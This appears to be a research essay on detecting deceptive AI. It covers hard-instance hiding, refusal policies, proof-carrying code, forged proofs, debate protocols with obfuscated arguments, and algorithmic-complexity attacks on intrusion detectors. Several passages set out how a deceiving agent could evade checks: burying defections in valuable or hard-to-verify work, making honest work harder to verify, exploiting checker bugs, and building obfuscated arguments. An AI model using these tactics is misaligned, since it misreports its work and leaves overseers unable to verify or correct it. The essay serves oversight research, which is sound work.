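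Bläser and Manthey show that satisfiability and graph colouring become tractable under some kinds of noise. Other problems, including a version of tiling, are as hard as any problem in the smoothed counterpart of NP that Bläser and Manthey define. Whether noise makes a detection problem easy therefore depends on both the problem and the kind of noise.

### Choosing a small part of a random instance

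Semi-random models combine chance and an adversary in other ways. Often, chance produces most of the instance, and the adversary then has a restricted choice. *Algorithms approaching the threshold for semi-random planted clique* (2022) discusses one such model with an adjustable parameter. At one setting of that parameter, the model becomes the ordinary worst case.

The model in *Algorithms approaching the threshold for semi-random planted clique* concerns cliques, sets of points in a network that are all linked to one another. Even an adversary who seems to be helping can make a clique harder to find. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) gives the example of an adversary who may only remove links outside a planted clique. Removing these links can defeat simple algorithms, even though it makes the clique stand out more.

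Suppose a network has 10,000 points, each pair is linked with probability 1/2, and someone plants a clique by linking 1,000 of the points to one another. Points in the clique have about 5,500 links each and the others have about 5,000, so an algorithm can find the clique by picking the points with the most links. If an adversary then removes all links between the clique and the rest of the network, points in the clique have only 999 links each, and the algorithm picks the wrong points.

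In an October 2010 blog post, *The converse of smoothed analysis*, Aaronson discusses a question from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. An adversary receives a random 3-SAT formula with enough clauses to be almost certainly unsatisfiable, and may delete any clauses it chooses. Gowers asked whether deciding if the remaining formula is satisfiable is still NP-hard. A deceiver is in a similar position if it can't invent evidence but can choose which true facts to pass on.

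Allan Sly sketched a proof that this much choice is enough. He divides the n variables into about n^ε equal groups, for some small ε. Within each group, the adversary keeps only clauses that hold both when all the group's variables are true and when all are false. If there are enough of these clauses, they almost certainly rule out every other assignment, so each group behaves like a single variable. The adversary can then reproduce any 3-SAT formula on the groups by keeping clauses that link three different groups.

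Sly estimates that about n^(1+ε) random clauses are enough, out of roughly n^3 possible ones. Aaronson says in the comments that the answer is unclear if the number of clauses is only proportional to n. Commenters question whether the result is NP-hardness in the usual sense, because the problem's definition includes an endless list of random clauses.

In *How to hide a clique?*, Feige and Grinberg (2020) prove more precise results about an adversary who sees a random network and then chooses where to plant a clique. If each pair of the n points is linked with probability 1/2 and the planted clique has at least about √n points, an efficient algorithm almost always finds the largest clique, wherever the adversary plants one. The algorithm first narrows the search until only about log n points remain undecided. It can then try every combination of those points, since 2^(log n) is only n.

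The result changes in sparser networks if the adversary plants an independent set, a set of points with no links between them. Suppose each pair of 10,000 points is linked with probability 1/100, and the adversary then removes all links among 5,000 points of its choice. The same method now leaves roughly √n × log n uncertain points, about 1,300 here ignoring constants, which is far too many to try every combination. Feige and Grinberg prove that for networks of this kind no efficient algorithm can reliably find an independent set of the planted size, unless efficient randomised algorithms exist for all of NP, although the 5,000 points would be easy to find if they were chosen at random.

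Their proof is also relevant to whether instances from hardness proofs can look ordinary. It hides a small, sparse, hard network H inside the large random one. The random network already contains an enormous number of copies of H, so adding one more hardly changes the distribution. The proof then plants an independent set, slightly smaller than the full size, among the points that have no links to H. The remaining points needed for a full-size set can come only from H, so any algorithm that finds such a set also solves H. The model gives the adversary unlimited computing power, but an efficient program can carry out this construction.

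A deceiver could therefore hide a hard instance in mostly random material, at least in this problem, but it would still need a hard H whose answer it knew. The hardness also applies only to the exact size of the set, because an efficient algorithm can find an independent set whose size, as a fraction of the planted set's size, approaches 1 as n grows. That approximation could be enough for a detector to expose the deception, unless the deception depended on the last few points.

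## Refusing what the detector cannot resolve

A hard instance helps a deceiver only if someone accepts it. A sound detector labels such an instance "unresolved", and the developer can refuse any instance with that label. The deceiver then gains nothing by choosing hard instances, and the detector catches the easy ones.

The critics' main premise, that honest instances are nearly always easy, helps the detector under this policy. If the premise is true, a detector that refuses hard instances will refuse few honest ones, and a hard instance is itself suspicious.

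### What refusal costs

Suppose a sound detector receives 10,000 submissions, of which 100 are deceptive, and the deceivers have made all 100 too hard to resolve. A developer who clears everything unresolved misses all 100. A developer who refuses everything unresolved misses none, but also refuses some honest work:

| Honest submissions unresolved | Honest submissions refused | Share of refusals that are deceptive |
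|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | 91% |
| 2% | 198 | 34% |
| 30% | 2,970 | 3% |

If a share d of submissions is deceptive and the detector can't resolve a share h of the honest ones, the deceptive share of refusals is d/(d + (1 − d)h). That share depends heavily on how common deception is. If only one submission in 10,000 were deceptive and h were 2%, about one refusal in 200 would be deceptive.

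Whether to refuse or clear depends on how much harm each error does. If h is 2%, refusal is the better policy when a missed deception does more than about twice as much harm as refusing one honest submission. If h is 30%, the threshold rises to about 30 times as much harm.

The developer can also give unresolved submissions more computing time. Suppose a longer run resolves nine-tenths of the 2,970 honest submissions but none of the deceptive ones, because they are planted instances. Then 297 honest submissions are still refused, and the deceptive share of refusals rises from 3% to 25%.

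Refusal is far less useful when the instance is the whole policy of a current language model. No known method can prove that such a model never defects, so h would be close to 100%, and the developer would have to refuse every model. Refusal is more practical for single outputs, such as programs and plans.

### Honest work that is hard to verify

The Linux kernel already refuses to run eBPF programs that it can't verify. These are small programs that users add to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. Since a faulty one could compromise the whole machine, the kernel's verifier must first prove that each program uses memory safely and always terminates. If the proof fails, the kernel rejects the program, even if nothing is wrong with it.

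*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up between 0 and 800 bytes, and the program limits the second to the remaining space, so they can never overflow the buffer. But the verifier tracks a separate range for each value. It calculates that the second record starts between 0 and 800 and is up to 800 bytes long, so the record might end at byte 1,600.

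The verifier also limits how many instructions it will examine, counting them on every path through the program. Twenty yes-or-no branches in a row can produce over a million paths, although the verifier skips those that lead to a state it has already covered. According to eBPF Docs, before version 5.2 of the kernel a program could have about 4,000 instructions, and the verifier would examine up to about 128,000. Both limits are now 1 million. *SafeBPF* (2024) notes that programs from unprivileged users still can't exceed 4,096 instructions. *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) explains that most programs never reach the complexity limit, but developers of the networking project Cilium regularly adjust their code to satisfy the verifier.

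*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers made to get programs past the verifier. All 72 original programs were safe. In 27 cases, developers had to split up a large program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of BMC, which speeds up a widely used caching system, had to split their code into seven programs.

These cases show that the verifier can reject a program for reasons unrelated to its author's intentions. They don't show how often rejections are mistaken, because the researchers looked only at workarounds. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives another example, in which the verifier rejects correct source code because of how the compiler translates it with optimisation turned off. Honest developers also write programs with real bugs, so a rejection here is weak evidence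 of deception.

### Pressure to make exceptions

If a policy blocks a lot of useful work, people will want exceptions, and a deceiver can exploit this. For example, if reviewers clear the unresolved submissions that seem most valuable, the deceiver will hide its defections in valuable work, or in work with an urgent deadline.

An AI agent whose work is mostly honest can also make the honest work needlessly hard to verify. If it raises the unresolved share of honest submissions from 2% to 30%, refusals become 10 times as common and each one looks much less suspicious. The developer can no longer assume that the deceiver's choices affect only deceptive instances. Comparing the agent's work with other agents' work on the same tasks could reveal this tactic, unless they all use it.

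Raising the verifier's limit to a million instructions let it accept more programs, but it still has to complete a proof for each one. This makes the higher limit a safer concession than letting a reviewer waive the proof, which gives up the protection entirely.

The developer can also ask for a simpler version, which is in effect what a rejection by the eBPF verifier requires. An honest author can often comply by splitting up or rewriting the program, but a deceiver would have to remove whatever made its defection hard to find.

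### Making the agent supply the proof

Instead of searching for a proof of safety, the developer can require the agent to provide one. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, introduced this method, called proof-carrying code, for programs that run inside an operating system's kernel. A year later, Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described it in more detail. It works as follows:

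1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which states exactly what a program may do and under what conditions.
2. The author writes the program and derives a logical formula from it. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy.
3. The author proves the formula and sends the proof with the program.
4. The recipient derives the formula again from the program it received and checks each step of the proof.

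The recipient doesn't need to trust the author. If someone alters the program or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. Necula reports that network filters with proofs ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in BPF, the kernel's older filter language, which had to check memory accesses while running.

Proof-carrying code favours honest authors because a false claim has no valid proof in a sound system. The maker of a planted instance knows a situation in which its policy defects, but this knowledge can't help it prove that the policy never defects. An honest author often knows why its program is safe because it designed the program to be safe.

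Even so, writing the proof can be hard. For each loop in the program, the author has to state a condition that stays true each time the loop repeats, and Necula calls finding such conditions very difficult in general. He doubted that this approach would scale to programs of realistic size and suggested having the compiler produce the proof as it translates the program. An author can also add checks that make the proof easier, such as one that stops the program before it reads outside its memory.

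Sun (2025), in *bpf*, would bring the method to eBPF with a set of changes submitted to the kernel's developers. When the verifier can't establish a safety condition, it writes a formula stating that the program reaches the point being checked and violates the condition. A solver outside the kernel then tries to prove the formula unsatisfiable. The solver has over 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel doesn't need to trust it because a checker of about 5,000 lines verifies the proof.

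With this addition, the kernel could accept 403 of 512 programs that it had rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took less than about 3 seconds to check. For the program with the 800-byte buffer, Cai and colleagues show a 33-step proof of 852 bytes. It recovers the relation that the verifier had lost, that the second record's start and maximum length always add up to 800.

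If proofs resolved honest submissions at the same rate in the earlier example, the number of unresolved honest submissions would fall from 2,970 to about 630, and the deceptive share of refusals would rise from 3% to about 14%.

But proof-carrying code needs a precise safety policy, and no one has written one that covers deception in general. An eBPF program can use memory safely and still send data to someone who shouldn't have it. An agent might be able to prove that its program never makes a payment without approval, but "never misleads anyone" is much harder to state as a formula. Debate between AI systems can also shift the burden for claims that lack formal proofs.

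### Safe policies without short proofs

If a policy circuit with n inputs never defects, a proof of this always exists, because one can list all 2^n situations and the circuit's decision in each. With 100 inputs, that list would be far too long to write down.

Most theorists doubt that every harmless circuit has a short, efficiently checkable proof that it is harmless, since NP would then equal coNP. In the resolution proof system, harmless circuits that encode the pigeonhole formulas have no short proof.

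A general program that never defects may have no proof of this, however long. If every such program had a proof in some sound system, a detector could run any given program on more and more inputs while searching through all possible proofs. It would eventually find either a defection or a proof, and so determine whether the program ever defects, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

However, an honest agent can also choose its instance. It needs only one policy that does the job and has a short proof of harmlessness. The agent described earlier defects if a pseudorandom generator maps its input to a stored string. If the string is truly random, the agent almost certainly never defects, but no one knows a general way to prove this briefly. An honest author can leave out the comparison. If the program needs it, for example to check a password, the author can prove that nothing forbidden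 happens even when the strings match.

This freedom is much smaller for neural networks. Developers don't choose each weight for a reason they could put in a proof, and training may never produce a version that is both capable and provably safe.

### Errors in the checker

Refusal works only if the detector is right when it clears something. The eBPF verifier has often cleared unsafe programs. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) notes that subtle errors in how the verifier tracks a program's state can cause this. It also describes vulnerabilities between components, when one stage relies on a guarantee that another doesn't preserve. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes Agni, a tool that tests whether the verifier's calculations with ranges and bits are sound. Researchers have run it on 16 versions of the kernel, and developers have used its findings to fix errors.

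Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the proof checker Sun proposed, even though a small checker should be easier to get right. Some of its rules were mathematically wrong. In other cases, it read the premises of a step but accepted the stated conclusion without checking it. The researchers showed that an attacker could use a forged proof to get the kernel to accept an unsafe program.

Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is unsatisfiable. They also proved that its running time and memory use grow at most linearly with input size, so an attacker can't stall it with a small certificate that takes a long time to check. Keel rejected the forgeries and, in a set of 1,891 certificates, accepted every valid one that the old checker had accepted, plus 16 that the old checker had wrongly rejected.

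Cai and colleagues used AI tools, including Claude Code, to help write the checker and the proofs about it. They didn't have to trust these tools, because the proof assistant Lean checked every proof. But people still have to make sure that the theorems state the intended properties. Keel's guarantee also assumes that the eBPF verifier writes the right formula and that the compiler translates Keel correctly.

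A deceiver facing a refusal policy would therefore do better to look for bugs in the checker than to build hard instances. Finding bugs requires detailed knowledge of the checker, while planting a hard instance does not.

### An opponent that fits no known type

Refusal can also help an agent that has no way to verify its opponent and can only watch what it does. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, study an agent whose opponent reasons one level deeper. The agent can model only simple opponents, while the deceiver can model the agent and predict how its beliefs will change. ("ℵ" is the Hebrew letter aleph.)

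The main test is a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender receives 1 unit and offers a share of it to a receiver, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver knows of three types of sender. One makes random offers, one insists on keeping at least 0.1, and one insists on keeping at least 0.5. Refusing can push the other two types towards better offers, but it has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver accepts whatever a random sender offers.

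The deceiver exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the self-interested types would be unlikely to make, and then offers very little. The receiver can't detect this with its usual reasoning, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of 12 offers. The same low offer 12 times has the same probability as any varied sequence, about 1 in 3 trillion.

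The aleph mechanism adds two tests for each known type of sender:

- The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from that type and compresses them with gzip, a common file-compression program. If the real offers compress much more or much less than the simulated ones, the type fails. Repeated low offers compress too well to look random.
- The receiver compares its total reward with the totals in simulated games. Accepting 12 random offers brings about 6 units on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. Twelve offers of 0.1 bring only 1.2.

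If a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once every type has failed, the receiver concludes that it faces someone it can't model and refuses all further offers. Refusing hurts both players, but a deceiver that foresees it has a reason to offer more.

With one choice of settings, the mechanism reduced the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40%. The receiver didn't always gain. Against the less demanding deceiver, the best settings doubled the receiver's reward from a baseline of 0.1 per round, but some others cut it to less than half the baseline. Against the deceiver that insisted on keeping half, the receiver earned less than 0.1 with nearly all settings, though the deceiver also lost heavily.

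With the loosest settings, the receiver wrongly cut off a truly random sender in somewhat less than half of games, and its average reward from such senders fell from 0.5 to about 0.4. With the strictest settings, it cut off almost all of them. As with the 30% of honest submissions in the earlier example, refusal does more harm when honest behaviour is hard to recognise.

Alon and colleagues also tested a zero-sum game in which one player knows the payoffs and the other has to infer them from the first player's moves. The informed player can bluff, but an opponent that reasons more deeply can detect and exploit the bluff. With the aleph mechanism, the informed player notices that its opponent is behaving unexpectedly and switches to the strategy with the best worst-case payoff, which in this game is to play truthfully. Both players then earn 0.

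Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows how the tests work. In the ultimatum game, the deceiver simulates the tests, varies its offers and raises some of them to stay within the tests' limits for as long as this benefits it. It can also predict when the receiver will stop cooperating. The tests therefore limit the deceiver's gains but don't make it honest, and a deceiver that imitates a known type perfectly will never trigger them.

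The mechanism works best against deceivers that need many visible moves to profit. Alon and colleagues warn that an opponent might behave generously until a last-minute betrayal. A policy that defects only on a rare trigger poses the same problem, because its earlier behaviour can be typical and the defection may be the first visible anomaly.

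## Debates in which a flaw cannot be located

AI debate is a proposal for checking claims that cannot be stated as a formula, which proof-carrying code cannot handle. Two AI systems argue about a claim before a judge, usually a person, who knows less than either of them. One debater defends the claim by splitting it into smaller claims that together support it. The other picks one that it thinks is false, the first debater splits that one too, and they continue until the judge can check what is left.

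*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. The reviewing debater objects that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The code's author traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes one call to a library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

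Here the detector is the whole debate, including the judge. The deceiver is a debater that defends a false claim, and the instance is the argument it chooses. Even if the claim is easy to refute, the deceiver can choose an argument for it whose flaw is hard to locate.

### Why honesty was expected to win

If a false claim follows logically from several smaller claims, at least one of those must be false. An honest opponent that can always recognise a false claim will pick one in each round, so the judge ends up with a false claim simple enough to check. With ten smaller claims per round and six rounds, the judge checks only one of the million claims at the bottom level of the argument.

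In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proved a general version of this result. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer when the debaters play optimally in a debate of polynomial length. A judge who could check only a single piece of evidence would be limited to NP.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A real debater may know that a claim is false without knowing which part of the argument for it is wrong.

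### How to hide an error from both sides

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. Say a dishonest debater wants to defend F, which both sides know to be false. It picks an unrelated statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

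The two claims together imply F, and exactly one is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, and otherwise the first is. An opponent that can't tell whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack.

The dishonest debater can split each claim again in the same way. To defend a claim A, it picks another uncertain statement B and claims "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A', then A". The number of claims doubles each round, so there are four after the second round and 1,024 after the tenth. Exactly one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

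If the judge has time to check 20 of the 1,024 claims, chosen at random, the chance of finding the false one is about 2%. A 90% chance would take 922 checks. An honest argument with 1,024 true claims passes every check, so in about 98% of cases the judge sees the same thing whether the argument is honest or not. Either way, one debater says the argument is sound and the other says there must be an error somewhere.

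A dishonest debater needs to know less than the maker of a planted instance, because it doesn't have to know where the error is. It only needs statements whose truth neither side can determine. Debate could therefore be vulnerable even in Impagliazzo's Pessiland, where nobody can efficiently generate hard instances together with their answers.

### Debates between people

Barnes and Christiano came across the problem when people debated physics questions, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. They chose judges who passed a reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges would find the debated questions hard.

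At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or ambiguous, so the researchers changed the rules. One new rule let a debater question an opponent's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. The new rules didn't stop obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying.

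Honest arguments were also long. In two examples, the honest side had made around 30 claims and written out less than half of its argument. The debaters' probabilities for the bottom-level claims differed by at most about four percentage points (roughly 100% against 96%). A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

This evidence consists of worked examples. The researchers hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, so the debates show that people can build such arguments but not how often the arguments would succeed.

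Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems for which an efficient randomised checker can verify a written proof of manageable length. MA is probably much smaller than PSPACE, and for problems in MA the debaters could simply write out the whole proof.

### Writing out every step

In the simplest case described in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem alone, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. For a legal contract of any length, a person would read only a small, fixed number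 of sentences.

Obfuscation doesn't work here because the honest debater can check the steps one by one. Each check is easy, and finding an error among 1,024 steps takes at most 1,024 checks. But the debaters have to produce the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this form can be far too long to write down even if the AI's own reasoning is short. For example, splitting every claim into ten, twelve times over, gives an argument with a trillion steps.

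### Estimating where the error might be

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the splitting but doesn't require the honest side to locate the error. The prover, Alice, answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that the answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
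2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. Bob's new probabilities imply a probability for the current claim. If it differs from the one he gave before, Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she named the right direction, and loses as much if she named the wrong one.
4. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new probabilities. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's estimate.

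In the logic example, Bob says that F is certainly false. He gives A and "if A, then F" a probability of 1/2 each and adds that exactly one of them is false. Suppose Alice then splits A into two claims. Bob gives each a probability of 3/4 and says that both are true with probability 1/2. This matches the probability he gave A, so Alice gains nothing.

After ten rounds, Bob's probability for the remaining claim is 1,023/1,024. If Alice says this is too low, she nearly always gains 1/1,024, but one time in 1,024 she loses 1,023/1,024, so her average gain is zero. To do better, she would have to know where the error is.

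### Which honest arguments fail

Bob can also use these probabilities dishonestly. Suppose Alice defends a true claim using 100 subclaims, all of which have to be true. Bob says that the claim is false because exactly one subclaim is false, and that each subclaim has a 1% chance of being the false one. His probabilities are consistent, and although he is completely wrong about the main claim, he is wrong by only one percentage point about each subclaim. An honest Bob would give the same probabilities for an obfuscated argument with 100 subclaims.

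Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest Alice can find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, at every split and for every ε, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. If a claim requires all 100 of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 100. If a claim depends on what most studies found, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the result.

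If there is a stable argument whose subclaims Alice can answer, her average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, where d is the number of rounds. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob can keep her average reward close to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. The second guarantee doesn't require stability.

The assumption therefore restricts the honest side's choice of argument but not the deceiver's. Mathematical proofs in which every step matters usually fail the test, as do legal or scientific arguments that depend on a single piece of evidence. The protocol rejects them even if they are correct, much as a developer might refuse every program that a verifier can't resolve.

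Alice needs only one stable argument, and sometimes she can make one by adding evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, say that enough independent pieces of evidence always make a stable argument possible, though they were describing an earlier version of the protocol. The judge would need reason to believe that the evidence is independent. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for machine-checked proofs instead.

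In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the theory but denied that it solved the original examples. She wrote that the difficulty had always been to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and that anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Her objection to calling the problem solved is fair, but the protocol still improves on ignoring all long arguments, because it accepts the stable ones.

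### What Bob has to know

The proof of the guarantee against a dishonest Alice assumes that Bob has access to everything Alice can compute, and Irving wrote in the comments that the protocol needs a "B knows what A knows" condition. Bob may be unable to give good probabilities if Alice is the stronger model or has planted an error using a secret he can't consult.

Bob's computation also grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. For ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, and for 99 it is about 10^89. The protocol is therefore practical only if each split produces few subclaims.

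The proof shows that a good Bob exists but gives no practical way to find one, since constructing him requires the true answers. It also fixes Alice's strategy before constructing Bob, so the deceiver commits first, whereas in the defenders' reply the deceiver chooses an instance after the developer has chosen the detector. Developers could imitate the proof's order by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, but a Bob trained against one Alice might fail against the next.

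The first preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the coauthors found the error and fixed it in the current version, dated July 2026.

### Random checks and their limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer for each. Bob calculates ρ for the argument, and Alice loses immediately if it exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

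In one example, a claim counts as true if most published papers support it. Suppose the claim is false, so at most 49 of 99 papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do, she is wrong about at least 17 of them, and Bob will find an error at least a quarter of the time by checking one of the 66 at random. If she says that only 50 do, one error could be enough to reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

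Over d rounds, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With five rounds of 99 subclaims each, Bob may need roughly this many debates to have a good chance of catching it:

| Alice's argument in each round | ρ | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | about 4 | about 1,000 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 50 | about 300 million |
| All 99 subclaims must be true | 99 | about 9.5 billion |

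Bob doesn't have to know which subclaims are false, and his strategy works against every Alice, so the developer can publish it in advance. The guarantee holds for each question separately, while prover-estimator debate's guarantee holds only on average over a distribution of questions.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions. Bob and the judge together must ask roughly ρ^d questions to check a given argument, even if Bob is honest. The theorem supports Barnes and Christiano, who suspected in 2020 that people could trust only arguments whose errors a random search would find. A protocol that avoids this limit would need some other source of information about how people judge.

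A similar condition appears in protocols without a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), a single AI proves its answer interactively. According to Li and colleagues, this works if the result survives errors in a small fraction of the human judgements (a special case of stability) or if the judgements have a certain algebraic structure.

### Tests with language models

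In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report the first full test of prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning, in which models adjust their behaviour to earn more reward. They trained two copies of a language model with about one billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions for up to 100 iterations, with larger models as the judge. Either the prover learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or the debates became uninformative.

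Guan and Hou argue that small scale wasn't the only cause, and that training doesn't reliably find the equilibrium the theory describes. But they tested a very small model, whose estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. They also trained it on the judge's answers to the subclaims, which wouldn't be available for subclaims that nobody can evaluate. Their result is evidence that the protocol is hard to train, but it leaves open whether the protocol works against hidden errors.

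Other forms of debate have done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained models on mathematics tasks with a language model as judge. When they trained a single model to earn high scores from the judge, its scores kept rising while its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem.

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* tests debate without training, by generating several responses and keeping the best. Choosing among ten raised accuracy by 20–40%. Where selection led debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes, more rounds of debate reduced the problem. But improving the critic along with the debater it criticises had no measurable benefit. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues its case unopposed, only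 when the judge's ability was above a threshold.

These experiments used tasks with known answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, so that researchers could measure accuracy. Testing for obfuscated arguments requires a different setup, in which the debaters know that a conclusion is wrong but cannot find the error. Irving wrote in 2025 that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem, and that his team hoped to build datasets for it and run more debates between people.

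## Evidence from software security and AI systems

Network security has a longer record than AI research of opponents choosing a detector's inputs. An intrusion detector inspects the traffic entering a network and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. Traffic arrives in small units called packets, and if the detector falls behind, packets get through uninspected. Two research groups tested whether an opponent could make a detector fall behind by sending traffic that takes unusually long to check.

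### Traffic that slows an intrusion detector

In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) studied programs that store data in hash tables. A hash table uses a formula, called a hash function, to assign each item to one of many buckets. If the items spread evenly, adding n of them takes time proportional to n. If they all land in one bucket, the program may have to search all the earlier items each time it adds a new one, so the total time grows like n^2.

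With b buckets, the probability that n random items all land in the same one is (1/b)^(n−1). For ten items and 1,000 buckets, this is 1 in 10^27. Programmers could reasonably ignore the worst case as long as nobody was choosing the items.

The researchers' main target was Bro, an intrusion detector that companies and universities used. Bro took 0.86 minutes of processor time to handle about 64,000 random packets and 44.5 minutes to handle the same number of specially chosen ones. Its speed fell from about 1,200 packets per second to 24. In a live test, specially chosen packets sent slowly enough for a dial-up modem made Bro drop 71% of incoming packets. At ten times that rate, it dropped 78%.

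Other programs were less affected. Squid, which stores copies of web pages, took only 38% longer to process chosen requests than random ones. A program that looks up internet addresses stopped any search after 100 entries, which limited the possible damage.

The results for the programming language Perl show most clearly that this weakness was specific to each program. Two versions of Perl used different hash functions, and the researchers prepared a set of about 90,000 strings against each. Each version took almost two hours to process the strings aimed at it and less than two seconds to process those aimed at the other. The deceptions in family B that D1 missed and D2 caught were hard for only one detector in the same way.

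According to Crosby and Wallach, such an attack works only if the hash function is fixed and known to the attacker, the attacker can predict or supply the inputs, and enough of those inputs reach the target. The defenders' reply likewise requires a deceiver to know the detector and have some control over the instance. Attackers could easily get both here, because the programs' source code was public and the programs accepted data from strangers. Preparing the strings for both versions of Perl also took only about an hour of processor time.

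To fix this, they propose universal hashing, in which the program secretly picks its hash function at random from a large family when it starts. For any two different inputs, the probability that the chosen function gives them the same value (a collision) is at most a small ε. Suppose ε is 1 in 4.3 billion and an attacker sends 65,536 inputs. These form about 2.1 billion pairs, so the expected number of collisions is at most about 0.5, whichever inputs the attacker picked. As with the randomised choice between D1 and D2, the guarantee holds only if the attacker chooses its inputs without learning which function the program picked.

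Universal hashing caused little slowdown. With data too large for the processor's fast memory, one version handled 33 megabytes per second, compared with 50 for the simplest hash function tested. In preliminary tests with Perl, running times differed by no more than 10% in either direction. The researchers didn't repeat the attack on Bro with the new functions, so the evidence for this repair consists of the proof and the speed tests.

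### A repair tested under attack

In *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS*, Smith, Estan and Jha (2006) measured both the damage from such attacks and the effect of a repair. They tested Snort, an open-source intrusion detector that reportedly had more than 150,000 active users. Their copy had 3,812 rules, each describing a known misuse as a series of conditions on a packet's contents. About 8% of the rules were vulnerable to these attacks to some degree.

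Snort normally took 20.6 seconds to inspect a gigabyte of traffic. Traffic aimed at one of its email rules took 31 million seconds per gigabyte, almost a year, which is 1.5 million times as long. For the other rules tested, the slowdown ranged from about 900 to 300,000 times.

Snort was slow on this traffic because it could test the same condition at the same place in a packet many times, although the result was always the same. For a rule with k conditions and a packet of n bytes, the running time could grow like n^k. The repair uses memoization, which stores each result so that the program doesn't compute it again. This reduces the bound to about k × n^2. With four conditions and 1,000 bytes, ignoring constant factors, that is 4 million steps instead of a trillion.

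With memoization and some further improvements, Snort took 126 seconds per gigabyte to process the traffic aimed at the email rule, slightly less than for ordinary email. All the measured attacks now took between four and nine times as long to process as average traffic. Snort still produced the same results, and its memory use rose by less than 0.1%.

The researchers also ran Snort on a live network and made 300 intrusion attempts of a kind it could recognise. It detected all 300 under normal conditions and none while it was receiving the slow traffic, which used only 4 kilobits per second. After the repair, it again detected all 300. Snort's developers adopted the repair, and a vulnerability record, CIRCL's *CVE-2006-6931 (GCVE-0-2006-6931)* (2007), lists only versions before 2.6.1 as affected.

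These experiments support one claim made by defenders of the hardness theorems, that a detector's performance on typical inputs can be almost useless for predicting its performance on inputs an opponent picks. Measuring Snort on a year of ordinary traffic, for example, would have given no warning of a millionfold slowdown.

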